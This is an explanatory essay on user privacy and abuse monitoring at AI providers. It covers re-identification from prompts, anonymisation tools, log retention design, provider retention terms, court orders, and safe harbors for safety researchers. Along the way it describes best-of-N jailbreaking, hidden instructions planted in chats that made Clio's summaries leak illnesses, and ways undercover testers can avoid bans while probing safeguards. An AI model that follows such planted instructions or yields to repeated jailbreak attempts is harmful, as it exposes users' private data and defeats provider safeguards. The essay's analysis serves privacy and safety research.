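A match that is wrong nine times out of ten would be too unreliable to justify reporting someone to the police. Each false match attributes a stranger's prompts to a registered customer. If the stranger is planning a murder, the police would visit the wrong person. An advertiser, however, might accept a one-in-ten chance of being right.

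The provider could accept only closer matches. For half of its matches to be correct while it still identified 100 chat users, it would have to cut the false acceptance rate from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. In practice, the stricter rule would also miss some of those 100 users.

The result is very different if most of the proxy's users once had named accounts. With 9,000 known users and 1,000 unknown ones, the same rates produce 900 correct matches and 100 false ones. This mix may be more realistic for a very popular provider, since many people try its ordinary service before they look for a private one. But such a provider would have to search many millions of customers, far more than in Pham and colleagues' tests, so its detection rate would probably be lower. It could narrow the search to customers who stopped using their accounts around the time the anonymous prompts began.

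The formula also casts doubt on one of Lermen and colleagues' more alarming results. They estimate that their attack would find at least 9 percent of people at 90 percent precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a matching account. That would require a false acceptance rate of about one in a million. The attack may be that accurate, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match, and even zero false acceptances in a test that small can't rule out a rate several hundred times higher.

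### Grouping prompts without naming anyone

Even if the provider can't name the patient, it may be able to tell that one person wrote several of the prompts. Pham and colleagues had software sort the anonymous conversations into groups, ideally one for each person. Suppose the patient wrote four conversations, and the software puts three of them in a group with one by someone else. For each of those three, precision is 3/4, because three of the group's four conversations are hers. Recall is also 3/4, because the group contains three of her four.

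The researchers averaged precision and recall over all conversations and combined them into a score between 0 and 1. The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 for programmers and 0.4 to 0.5 for general chat, while simple baselines, such as putting all conversations in one group, scored 0.1 to 0.3. The best methods' groups still contain many mistakes, but they partly restore the pseudonym that unlinkable tokens are supposed to remove. A provider that also knew when the requests were made might do better.

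Grouping similar conversations could also help a provider notice that a dozen harmless-looking questions came from one person. But someone who deliberately spreads a plan over different subjects would probably be among the hardest to catch, because their conversations would be less similar.

### Rewriting and scrubbing

Users can try to avoid being identified by changing their text before sending it, but people are not good at judging what to change. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans what a language model could infer from short texts, and their answers were only a little better than chance.

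Writing style alone may be enough to identify someone who has published a lot. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) gave three AI models a paragraph from an unpublished post, another short passage and an email, and each model named him every time. None recognised his college application drafts from 2003. He suggests asking a model to rewrite anonymous texts in another writer's style. That might mislead a model guessing from style, but it would leave clues in the content, such as the dancers, musicians and fans in a hall that his email discussed.

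Pham and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting. A program called StyleRemix made every prompt more formal and put it in the active voice. The Open Anonymity Project's scrubber replaced names, employers and places with placeholders, and also removed emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases. Neither made much difference to detection. Rewriting usually leaves the subject of a conversation intact, and a defence has to disguise all of a user's conversations because the provider needs to recognise only one. An AI judge gave the scrubbed prompts about 4.8 out of 5 for preserving what the user wanted.

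The researchers also tested a defence of their own, which added a message to each conversation meant to make the embedding model represent the conversation as being about something else, such as beekeeping. This disrupted grouping more than the other defences did, but hardly affected detection. A provider that knows about this defence can also look for the added message and delete it.

Another program, DP-MLM, replaces words at random in a way that mathematically limits what the new text can reveal. A number called ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives more privacy but damages the text more. At ε = 100 the prompts had become unintelligible, but the limit was still too loose to stop the attack from detecting about 40 to 50 percent of the programmers.

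Wen and Li compared defences against agents that search the web. They used 143 of their artificial interviews, all of which at least one agent had previously identified, and averaged the results of 12 model set-ups:

| What they changed | Interviews identified |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75% |
| Masked names, places and the like | 62% |
| Masked them and paraphrased the text | 46% |
| Removed passages that a model had learned to recognise as revealing | 35% |
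| Replaced true details with false ones | 34% |
| Told the attacking agent to respect privacy | 22% |

These averages don't show how much a determined attacker can gain by trying several models. After masking, 85 percent of the interviews were still identified by at least one agent. False details worked better than masking, but some agents treated the contradictions as errors in the transcript and named the right person anyway. False details are also a poor choice for medical questions, because a patient who changes her age or symptoms to hide who she is may get the wrong advice.

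The instruction to respect privacy works only if the attacker cooperates, so it doesn't protect users from a provider that wants to identify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody when given this instruction, but the right name still appeared in its search results for 62 percent of the interviews. Anyone who kept those results could use them to identify the people interviewed.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a stronger anonymisation system called AURA. A model with web search first looks for details that could identify the writer, including unusual ones that a list of names and places would miss. AURA masks these details and writes several replacements. Other models then check how much each version still reveals and how much useful information it has lost, and AURA keeps the best version.

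A test of AURA used 53 of Anthropic's published interviews that earlier attacks had linked to a person or a small group. Three agents identified 0 to 7 of them after AURA's treatment, 10 to 12 after an older AI method, and 26 to 40 after ordinary masking. AURA kept about 72 to 76 percent of the information a researcher might want, while ordinary masking kept 96 percent.

This is a clear improvement for someone who publishes interviews, but it would be harder to use on live prompts. The patient would have to let a model search the web for the details that identify her, which could reveal those details to another company. Her doctor or the chatbot might also need the details that AURA would blur. Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they tested AURA against web searches, not against a provider that compares prompts with years of the same person's conversations.

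### What unlinkable payment and routing still protect

The provider sees the whole request, so even a perfect payment scheme won't hide a patient if the text identifies her. In the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, one reply was that payment and content are separate layers. That is sensible advice for engineers, since removing identifying details from a prompt is pointless if it arrives with a name and credit card number.

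Hiding payment details and address works best for someone who asks a few short, common questions and has never had a named account with the provider. The provider then has no earlier conversations under that person's name to compare with the new ones. It works worst for a programmer who has spent a year on one unusual project.

Between these extremes, unlinkability still limits what one mistake reveals. Suppose the patient has 27 conversations, one of which mentions her employer and her town. If they all carry the same pseudonym, anyone who identifies her from that conversation can read the other 26 under her name. If each has its own session key, an attacker has to connect the others separately, and Pham and colleagues' grouping results suggest he would miss some and include some that aren't hers.

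It also changes what a provider can give to a court. A provider without a table like Helsingius's could hand over the prompts and perhaps a list of likely authors, but in the general chat example nine out of ten matches would be wrong. An investigator could still use the list as a lead, so innocent people on it might have to explain themselves. For the programmers, 18 of 21 matches would be right, so the lack of a table would protect them much less.

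The most reliable way to keep a revealing question from the provider is not to send it. The participant who made the point about separate layers also suggested using a mix network and having a small model on the user's device clean up requests, though Pham and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on the cleaning. On The Brave Technologist, Ken Liu of the Open Anonymity Project describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which a private model, on the user's device or in sealed hardware, has access to everything about her and passes on only what another model needs for a particular task. The private model could answer most personal questions itself. The patient might discuss her diagnosis, her job and her employer with it, and it would send the provider only a question about which tests doctors usually order for a lump in the neck.

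## What to log, for how long, and who may link it

The provider has to decide whether to keep each request it receives, under what code and for how long. Some checks for misuse need only the current request, while others need weeks of history.

### How much each check has to connect

If someone asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, a provider can detect the request with a classifier, refuse it and then delete it. OpenAI has checked requests this way for business customers with *zero data retention*, which means it doesn't keep their prompts and replies after answering. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately.

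Repeated attempts require a little memory. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If the provider counts refusals and closes the session after ten, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The count contains no text and can expire within an hour, like the counters that nym.alias.net kept in memory. But an attacker can avoid the limit by starting a new session after every ninth refusal.

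A plan spread over weeks is harder to detect, because the provider can't know in advance which harmless-looking questions belong together. It has to keep the questions or some description of them. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI policy manager gives the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask the same questions at work, so even the combination is only a reason to look more closely.

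When one actor runs many accounts, the provider has to compare the accounts with each other:

| Misuse | What the provider has to connect | What it has to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A blunt request | Nothing | Nothing after the answer |
| Hundreds of attempts at one prompt | Requests in one session | A count, for about an hour |
| A plan spread over weeks | One person's requests | Text or descriptions, for weeks |
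| Many accounts run by one actor | Different people's accounts | Payment, network and timing details, often only for days |

### When linking is the defence

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes misuse that hardly anyone could have found by reading single conversations. *Distillation* means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counts over 16 million exchanges in total and attributes over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

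That is an average of about 690 exchanges per account, which a programmer using Claude as an agent could easily reach. Many of the prompts were also unremarkable. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

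Closing accounts one by one would not have worked. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this story and uses it to argue for export controls on computer chips. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check whether it named the right companies. But the case for linking accounts doesn't depend on who was behind them.

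Relays and unlinkable tokens remove most of the clues, such as network addresses and payment methods. If the 24,000 accounts had been anonymous token holders, Anthropic could still have noticed and refused the repeated prompts. But it could not have seen that the senders shared a credit card, nor could it have closed their accounts as a group.

The same clues can also identify individuals. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. A provider can use the same methods to identify ordinary users, such as the patient with the lump in her neck.

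A provider doesn't need to keep such clues for long to notice a campaign of this size. Even if MiniMax had spread its 13 million exchanges over a year, it would have sent about 36,000 a day. The man planning to kill his former partner may take longer to notice, since he may use one account and ask one question a day. To catch both, a provider can compare many accounts over a few days and follow single accounts for longer, without keeping everything about everyone for the longer period.

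### A design for the log

A provider with direct accounts could organise its records as follows:

1. It checks each request on arrival and updates counters that exist only in memory.
2. It stores the exchange under a pseudonym, code = HMAC(kₚ, account number), where kₚ is a random key for the current period. This is the keyed hash from earlier, except that the provider makes a new key each period instead of adding the month to the calculation. It can then destroy old keys.
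3. It keeps names and payment details in a separate database, and the key in a third system. The people who read the log have no access to either.
4. It turns network addresses and card numbers into codes with a key that changes daily, and deletes these codes after a week. An analyst can see that 400 accounts used one card today without seeing the card number.
5. It deletes ordinary exchanges after 30 days, including any backups, and destroys each key once the last exchange stored under it has gone. A key for January would last until 2 March.
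6. It copies flagged exchanges to a separate store with a later deletion date. If a reviewer finds an exchange harmless, the provider deletes the copy immediately.
7. To find out whose exchange it was, two people from different teams have to agree. The system that holds the key then runs the list of accounts through the calculation and returns the one that matches. It records who asked, who agreed and why, in a file that neither of them can change.

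In the earlier example, eleven out of twelve flagged people had done nothing wrong. Without the sixth step, the provider might keep their exchanges for years.

The two approvers have to be available at any hour for emergencies, or the plotter's former partner won't be warned until the office opens.

Anthropic already does part of this for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when software has flagged a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic doesn't mention requiring a second person to agree.

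Keeping the records apart protects users from a curious employee or a thief who copies one database, but not from the provider itself, which can link the records whenever it chooses to or a court orders it to. Helsingius was in the same position with his table of addresses. To give up the ability to link the records alone, the provider has to give part of the key to an outside party.

### Ten conversations a day

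The provider also has to choose how long each pseudonym lasts. Suppose the patient and the plotter each have 10 conversations a day. A monthly pseudonym links 300 of a person's conversations, and a daily one links 10. If the plotter discusses his plan in one conversation a day for 12 days, a reviewer or a program can see those 12 together among his other conversations under a monthly pseudonym, but under daily pseudonyms each appears as a single odd question in a batch of 10.

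Even with monthly pseudonyms, his questions will fall under two codes if he starts after the 19th of a 30-day month, although at least six of them will share a code.

If each request carries two codes from overlapping periods, the codes can be linked in a chain for as long as the records last. For example, one code could change on the 1st of each month and the other on the 16th, so that every 12-day stretch falls entirely within one code's period. The second code stays the same when the first one changes, so it connects the first code's January value to its February value, and the same happens each month.

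Deletion avoids this problem. If the provider uses one lasting code but deletes everything after 30 days, any 12-day plan is visible in full at some point, and the log never contains more than 300 of a person's conversations. The table shows what someone who steals the log after a year would find:

| Arrangement | Can the provider see a 12-day plan? | What the thief gets for one user |
| --- | --- | --- |
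| One lasting code, no deletion | Yes | 3,650 conversations under one code |
| Monthly codes, no deletion | Fully or in part | 12 groups of about 300 |
| Daily codes, no deletion | No | 365 groups of 10 |
| One lasting code, deletion after 30 days | Yes | 300 conversations under one code |
| Daily codes, deletion after 30 days | No | 30 groups of 10 |

Without deletion, changing the codes protects people less than the table suggests, because the text can connect the groups again. Suppose a thief also has some of the patient's older conversations under her name, and each new conversation independently has a 3 percent chance of giving her away. He would recognise a batch of ten with a probability of

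1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

Over a month he would recognise about eight of her 30 daily batches, or about 79 of her 300 conversations. If the conversations had no codes, he would recognise only nine of them. With a monthly code he would almost certainly recognise all 300. Real conversations aren't independent, since someone waiting for a biopsy result may mention it every day, so the batches could be easier or harder to connect than estimated here.

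A provider should decide when to delete records before deciding how often to change the codes. Changing the codes still helps, because it makes it harder to combine copies of the log from different times, such as one leaked in March and another leaked in October.

A 30-day limit also has a drawback. If the plotter asks one question a week for three months, the provider will never have more than five of them at once. The provider could keep brief descriptions, such as "asked about poisons", after deleting the text, but then nobody could check whether a description was right.

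### Learning from chats that nobody reads

Some of what providers want from their logs concerns groups of users instead of individuals. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain, it works in stages:

1. A model describes each conversation, for instance by its topic, and leaves out private details.
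2. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones.
3. It discards any group that contains too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes groups that still reveal something private.

An analyst using Clio might learn that several thousand conversations concerned medical tests without seeing any individual patient's conversation. An audit of Clio's output for 5,000 real conversations found no groups with private information. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 percent into the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

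When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule on its own, but staff investigated the accounts and banned them for acting together. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on a Clio group.

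Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes made by its classifiers, which had wrongly flagged people asking for help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players describing their monsters' fighting strength.

Clio can't find the plotter, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for detecting a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

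Clio's privacy protections also depend on models following their instructions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) planted chats with hidden instructions in their own copy of Clio and got its summaries to reveal the illness in up to 65 percent of the artificial medical chats they targeted.

Clio reduces how much staff read, but software still processes every conversation in the sample, and the provider has to keep the text until that is done. A provider could run such a system every day and then delete the text of ordinary conversations sooner. It would keep its statistics but could no longer look back at one person's requests.

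### What the providers keep now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep some prompts and replies to look for abuse. As of December 2026, their main terms are roughly these:

| Service | Ordinary exchanges | Flagged exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Longer if necessary to prevent harm |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
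| Claude Fable and Mythos, business customers | 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Google Cloud, standard monitoring | Not logged for this purpose | Prompts for up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |

All these periods can be longer if the law requires it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also sets a seven-year limit on keeping the scores that its safety software assigns to flagged chats. If users let Anthropic train models on their chats, it may keep those chats for up to five years in a form meant not to identify anyone. The figure for the Gemini API, which developers use to reach Google's models directly, comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

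Zero data retention is available only to business customers, usually after the provider approves them, and it has several exceptions. At OpenAI, some functions still keep data, including stored conversations and uploaded files. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from an individual customer for specific models, after giving written notice. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that staff can't review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep exchanges that its software flags and let staff read them.

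In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models so it could look for misuse across many requests. The affected models are three versions each of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, according to *Covered Models*. As a temporary exception, some business customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic may withdraw the exception if someone misuses it.

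Google Cloud normally logs a customer's prompts only if its software finds something suspicious. Customers with a particular kind of contract are exempt, and others can apply for an exemption. But Google Cloud logs everything when customers use Fable or Mythos, and zero retention may not be possible.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Anthropic's Fable 5 because of the retention rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed ways to look for patterns without keeping readable text themselves.

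OpenAI's Private Safety Processing examines exchanges that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the data can also stay in the customer's cloud storage, and the software sends its warnings to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, no Anthropic employee has to review anything.

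The DeepLearning.AI article objects that "our employees can't see it" doesn't mean "our systems can't see it". The companies' software has to decrypt the text to check it, wherever the customer stores it. This fairly describes both systems, but keeping employees out is still useful, because a customer that holds the keys can stop the checks and a provider without readable copies would expose less in a leak.

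A more serious limitation is that these arrangements assume an honest customer. A bank will want to act on a warning that somebody has stolen an employee's password, but the operator of 20,000 fraudulent accounts would only learn from a warning that he had been noticed. Also, if each customer's records are kept separately, a campaign that uses many customers' accounts may not stand out in any of them. Such systems therefore suit organisations that the provider has already vetted.

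They also don't help the patient if she uses an ordinary chatbot. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero retention doesn't cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. If she uses a health application whose developer has zero retention, OpenAI won't keep her questions, but the developer still might.

### How logs end up serving other purposes

A provider that collects logs only to stop abuse can't guarantee that nobody will use them for anything else. In 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. The newspaper wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that, according to OpenAI, customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

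OpenAI's obligation to preserve new chats ended that September. But the court also ordered it to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million conversations and give the sample to the newspaper's side. A second judge upheld this order in January 2026. The recipients had to keep the chats confidential, but if even one conversation in a thousand contained enough to identify its writer, the sample would include 20,000 of them.

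OpenAI promises ChatGPT's business customers that it removes deleted conversations within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". Any honest provider has to make this exception. A preservation order can't bring back what the provider has already deleted, so a short retention period protects everything older than that period. Destroying keys on schedule gives similar protection, but only until the order arrives, because a court would probably want the provider to preserve the keys too.

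Courts can also order a provider to identify a user. In October 2025 Thomas Brewster reported in Forbes on what seemed to be the first known US warrant for OpenAI's information about who had written particular prompts. A suspect in a child abuse investigation had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared those prompts with the agent.

Changing pseudonyms wouldn't prevent this. A provider could search its log for the text, find the code and calculate which account it belongs to. In this case most people would want it to. But an employer who had seen one of the patient's questions could seek the same search through a lawsuit, and the provider's two approvers couldn't refuse once a court had ordered it. The provider would be unable to identify her only if it had deleted the text or the key, or had never known who she was.

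Logs can also change hands when a company fails. Character.AI, whose users chatted with artificial companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but a court must still approve the sale. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), states that the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

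Users of a companion service often want it to remember their conversations for longer than 30 days, so the provider can't protect them with a short retention period. It could instead encrypt the history with a key that stays on the user's device, so that a buyer of the service couldn't read it unless the user came back. Otherwise users have to rely on a new owner they didn't choose to keep the old owner's promises.

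### Pseudonymous logs under European law

European law restricts what companies may do with personal data, so it matters whether a log kept under pseudonyms counts as personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the list that connected the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the agency should have told these people that Deloitte would receive their data.

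The court ruled that a personal opinion is information about whoever holds it. The comments therefore remained personal data for the agency, which could look up the authors. For Deloitte they might not be personal data, if it had no reasonable means of finding out who the authors were. However, the agency's duty to inform people depended on what the agency itself could find out when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte knew the names. The case concerned the data rules for EU institutions, but the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to companies, defines personal data in the same way.

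As long as a provider with direct accounts has the key and the list of accounts, its log fairly clearly contains personal data, however often the provider changes the codes. The provider therefore needs a legal ground for keeping the log and may not keep it longer than its purpose requires, and the patient can ask for a copy of her own conversations.

A provider that knows a tutoring application's pupils only by keyed codes has a better argument, since it can't work out who they are from the codes. The codes alone may not be personal data in its hands. But the provider also receives the prompts, and if software can identify some of their writers for a few dollars, it will struggle to argue that it has no reasonable means of doing so. The application's developer can't use this argument, because it knows its users. It has to tell them that their questions go to the provider, even if the provider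 never learns their names.

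## Access for safety researchers and outside testers

A provider that searches its logs for abuse will also find people who are testing its safeguards. Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot would help a man who is planning to kill his former partner if he split his plan into harmless-looking questions. She has to ask those questions herself, and her requests will look just like his to the provider. She wants some assurance that the provider won't close her account.

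To check how a chatbot treats the public, an outside tester such as a consumer group needs to look like an ordinary user, because a provider that recognises a test can handle it differently. A tester who identifies herself to avoid a ban can no longer do this, so one arrangement rarely both protects testers from bans and keeps them unrecognised.

### Promises not to punish research

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Longpre and colleagues withhold most details to protect the researchers. In the case they do describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The evidence comes partly from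 informal discussions with people who had done such research, so it can't show how many others the risk of suspension deterred.

Some researchers have asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

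These promises depend on a researcher's conduct rather than her identity. An abuser would gain little by calling himself a researcher, because he would have to show afterwards that he had followed the rules. But a company can't promise immunity from criminal law, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, a lawyer at HackerOne, which connects organisations with people who find security flaws, warned that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

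Someone also has to judge whether the researcher acted in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta and Anthropic made that decision themselves. The paper treats a more independent judgement as the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, since a company could otherwise dismiss embarrassing research as bad faith. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its own safe harbor promise to academic research on model safety.

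HackerOne (2026) has published a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. Those that do agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else makes a claim against her. The promise covers only systems the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the researcher tests a tutoring app that runs on another company's model, the app maker's promise doesn't stop the model provider from blocking her.

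Under a promise of this kind, a researcher doesn't have to reveal anything about herself until her account is blocked. She then has to come forward, and the provider has to be able to reverse the block. OpenAI currently can't reverse a block on an individual safety identifier.

### Special access from the provider

Providers also offer vetted users models that refuse fewer requests. In December 2026, the main programmes for cybersecurity and biology were these:

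| Programme | Who can apply | Permitted work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defending systems and analysing malicious software |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attempts to break into systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The same for critical systems, such as power grids |
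| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Defending systems and analysing malicious software |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Advanced authorised security tests |
| OpenAI, trusted access for biology | Organisations | Approved biological research |

All of these access programs require applicants to identify themselves or their organisation. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual needs a government photo ID. A security testing firm that applies for Red Team Access can submit an accreditation from an independent body such as CREST, but Anthropic still learns the firm's name and decides whether to grant access. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data, and OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention in Daybreak by default.

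The biology programmes are still changing. OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In August, Anthropic was still blocking professional biology questions on its Fable models, but had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government. Even for approved users, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* blocks answers that would help someone make a weapon.

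The provider can also take access away. Anthropic may withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets the company suspend access without a refund, and requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and appoint someone to watch for it among their own staff. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised, but they had to reapply, with no guarantee of readmission.

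These programmes are of little use to researchers who want to test the chatbot itself. Anthropic's Red Team Access, despite its name, is for people who use Claude to attack computer networks with the owner's permission. A researcher can't find out what a provider's safeguards would have stopped if the provider relaxes them for her.

OpenAI has a network of outside testers for its own models, but CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects them and commissions their work, and that some work only five to ten hours a year. Testers who depend on the company for access have a reason not to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues also describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into its programmes.

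### Tests that look like ordinary use

Suppose a model's safeguards fail on 5 percent of forbidden prompts from the public, but on only 1 percent from accounts that the provider knows belong to testers. A known tester who sends 1,000 such prompts gets about 10 forbidden answers, while an undercover tester gets about 50. The difference may arise because the provider has people watch the testers' accounts more closely, even if it has no intention of cheating.

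A tester can check for such a difference by sending the same prompts through a known account and an undercover one, if she sends enough of them. With 100 prompts through each, she might get one forbidden answer from the known account and five from the undercover one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 11 percent of the time.

If a safety researcher sends 1,000 forbidden prompts from an ordinary account, the provider will probably close it long before she finishes. If she spreads them over 100 accounts, she looks like someone running a fraudulent network. Unlinkable tickets like those of the Open Anonymity Project would make each session look like it came from a different customer. But the provider might then close the account of the station that issued her access keys, so she should get the station operator's agreement first or run her own station.

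An outside tester also has to write new prompts, because a provider can recognise questions from a published test. If she has used a named account for years, the provider may also recognise her style or her subject.

A researcher who tests a model undercover can protect herself by giving her plan to an independent body before she starts. The body reads the plan, dates it and keeps it secret. If the provider accuses her of abuse, the body can confirm that it approved the test beforehand. An abuser can't arrange this after being caught. Longpre and colleagues also suggest registering research in advance, as part of the companies' own access programmes, but an undercover test has to be registered where the provider can't see it.

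### Accreditation without a name

Such a body could also check testers' identities and qualifications and give them anonymous credentials that prove their accreditation to any provider.

Longpre and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement that needs no new cryptography. Universities, non-profit organisations or a public research programme would choose researchers and let them send requests under the organisation's own API key. The provider would see which organisation a request came from, and the organisation would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as such an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

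Either way, the tester may have little to hide in. Suppose a body accredits 200 people, of whom 5 work on dangerous viruses, and the provider receives accredited prompts about viruses. Going by the subject, it gives a 90 percent chance that one of the five sent them and divides the other 10 percent among the remaining 195 people. Each specialist then has an 18 percent chance of being the sender, and everyone else has about 0.05 percent. The entropy is

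H = −5 × 0.18 log₂ 0.18 − 195 × (0.1/195) log₂ (0.1/195) ≈ 3.3 bits,

so the 200 people provide only as much cover as 10 equally likely suspects. If the provider is sure that a specialist wrote the prompts, five suspects remain. Two more clues that each rule out half of them, such as working hours and spelling, would leave about one. Testers also publish papers, which makes them easy to identify for the same reason as the scientists whose interviews researchers matched to their work.

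A larger group would hide her better. With 2,000 accredited people in the same proportions, 50 would work on viruses. But suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of misusing the access or losing it to a thief. The chance of at least one such incident in a year rises from

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

to

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

The accrediting body also has to decide how specific each accreditation should be. Suppose it accredits 200 testers, five of whom work on viruses. If those five get a separate accreditation, each has an anonymity set of only five people, even before she enters a prompt. A single accreditation for all 200 would make her harder to identify, but it would also exempt the other 195 from virus-related safeguards that they have no reason to bypass.

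A researcher testing ordinary safeguards can avoid this problem by sending her prompts as an ordinary customer and using her accreditation credential only if the provider penalises her. She then proves that the disputed request was hers and that she held a valid accreditation when she sent it. Until then, she can hide among all the customers who use the same kind of token.

A researcher's anonymity will often end when she publishes, because the provider can search its logs for the prompts in her paper. By then the provider can no longer interfere with the test, but it can still ban her, so she also needs a promise that it won't punish good-faith research.

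### Unnamed volunteers with a track record

OONI, which measures internet censorship, has built a credential for contributors whose names it doesn't know. Its volunteers run a program called OONI Probe, which checks whether their networks block particular websites, and OONI publishes the results. Someone could submit false measurements to discredit the data. User accounts would make this harder, but could put volunteers in danger. Even giving each copy of the program a permanent random number would be risky, because anyone could follow that number through the public data and see when a volunteer was at home, at work or travelling.

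OONI therefore wanted each volunteer to have a different pseudonym on every network. It also wanted volunteers to be able to prove roughly how long they had taken part and how many measurements they had submitted, without being able to forge either figure.

The credential that OONI designed stays on the volunteer's device and contains a secret number, the date she joined and a count of her measurements. The device calculates

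pseudonym = secret × network value,

using a kind of arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse. With each submission, it proves that the count lies in a certain range, for example above 1,000. The server then helps it replace the credential with one in which

new count = old count + 1,

without seeing either number. This resembles the way Anonymous Credit Tokens update a hidden balance.

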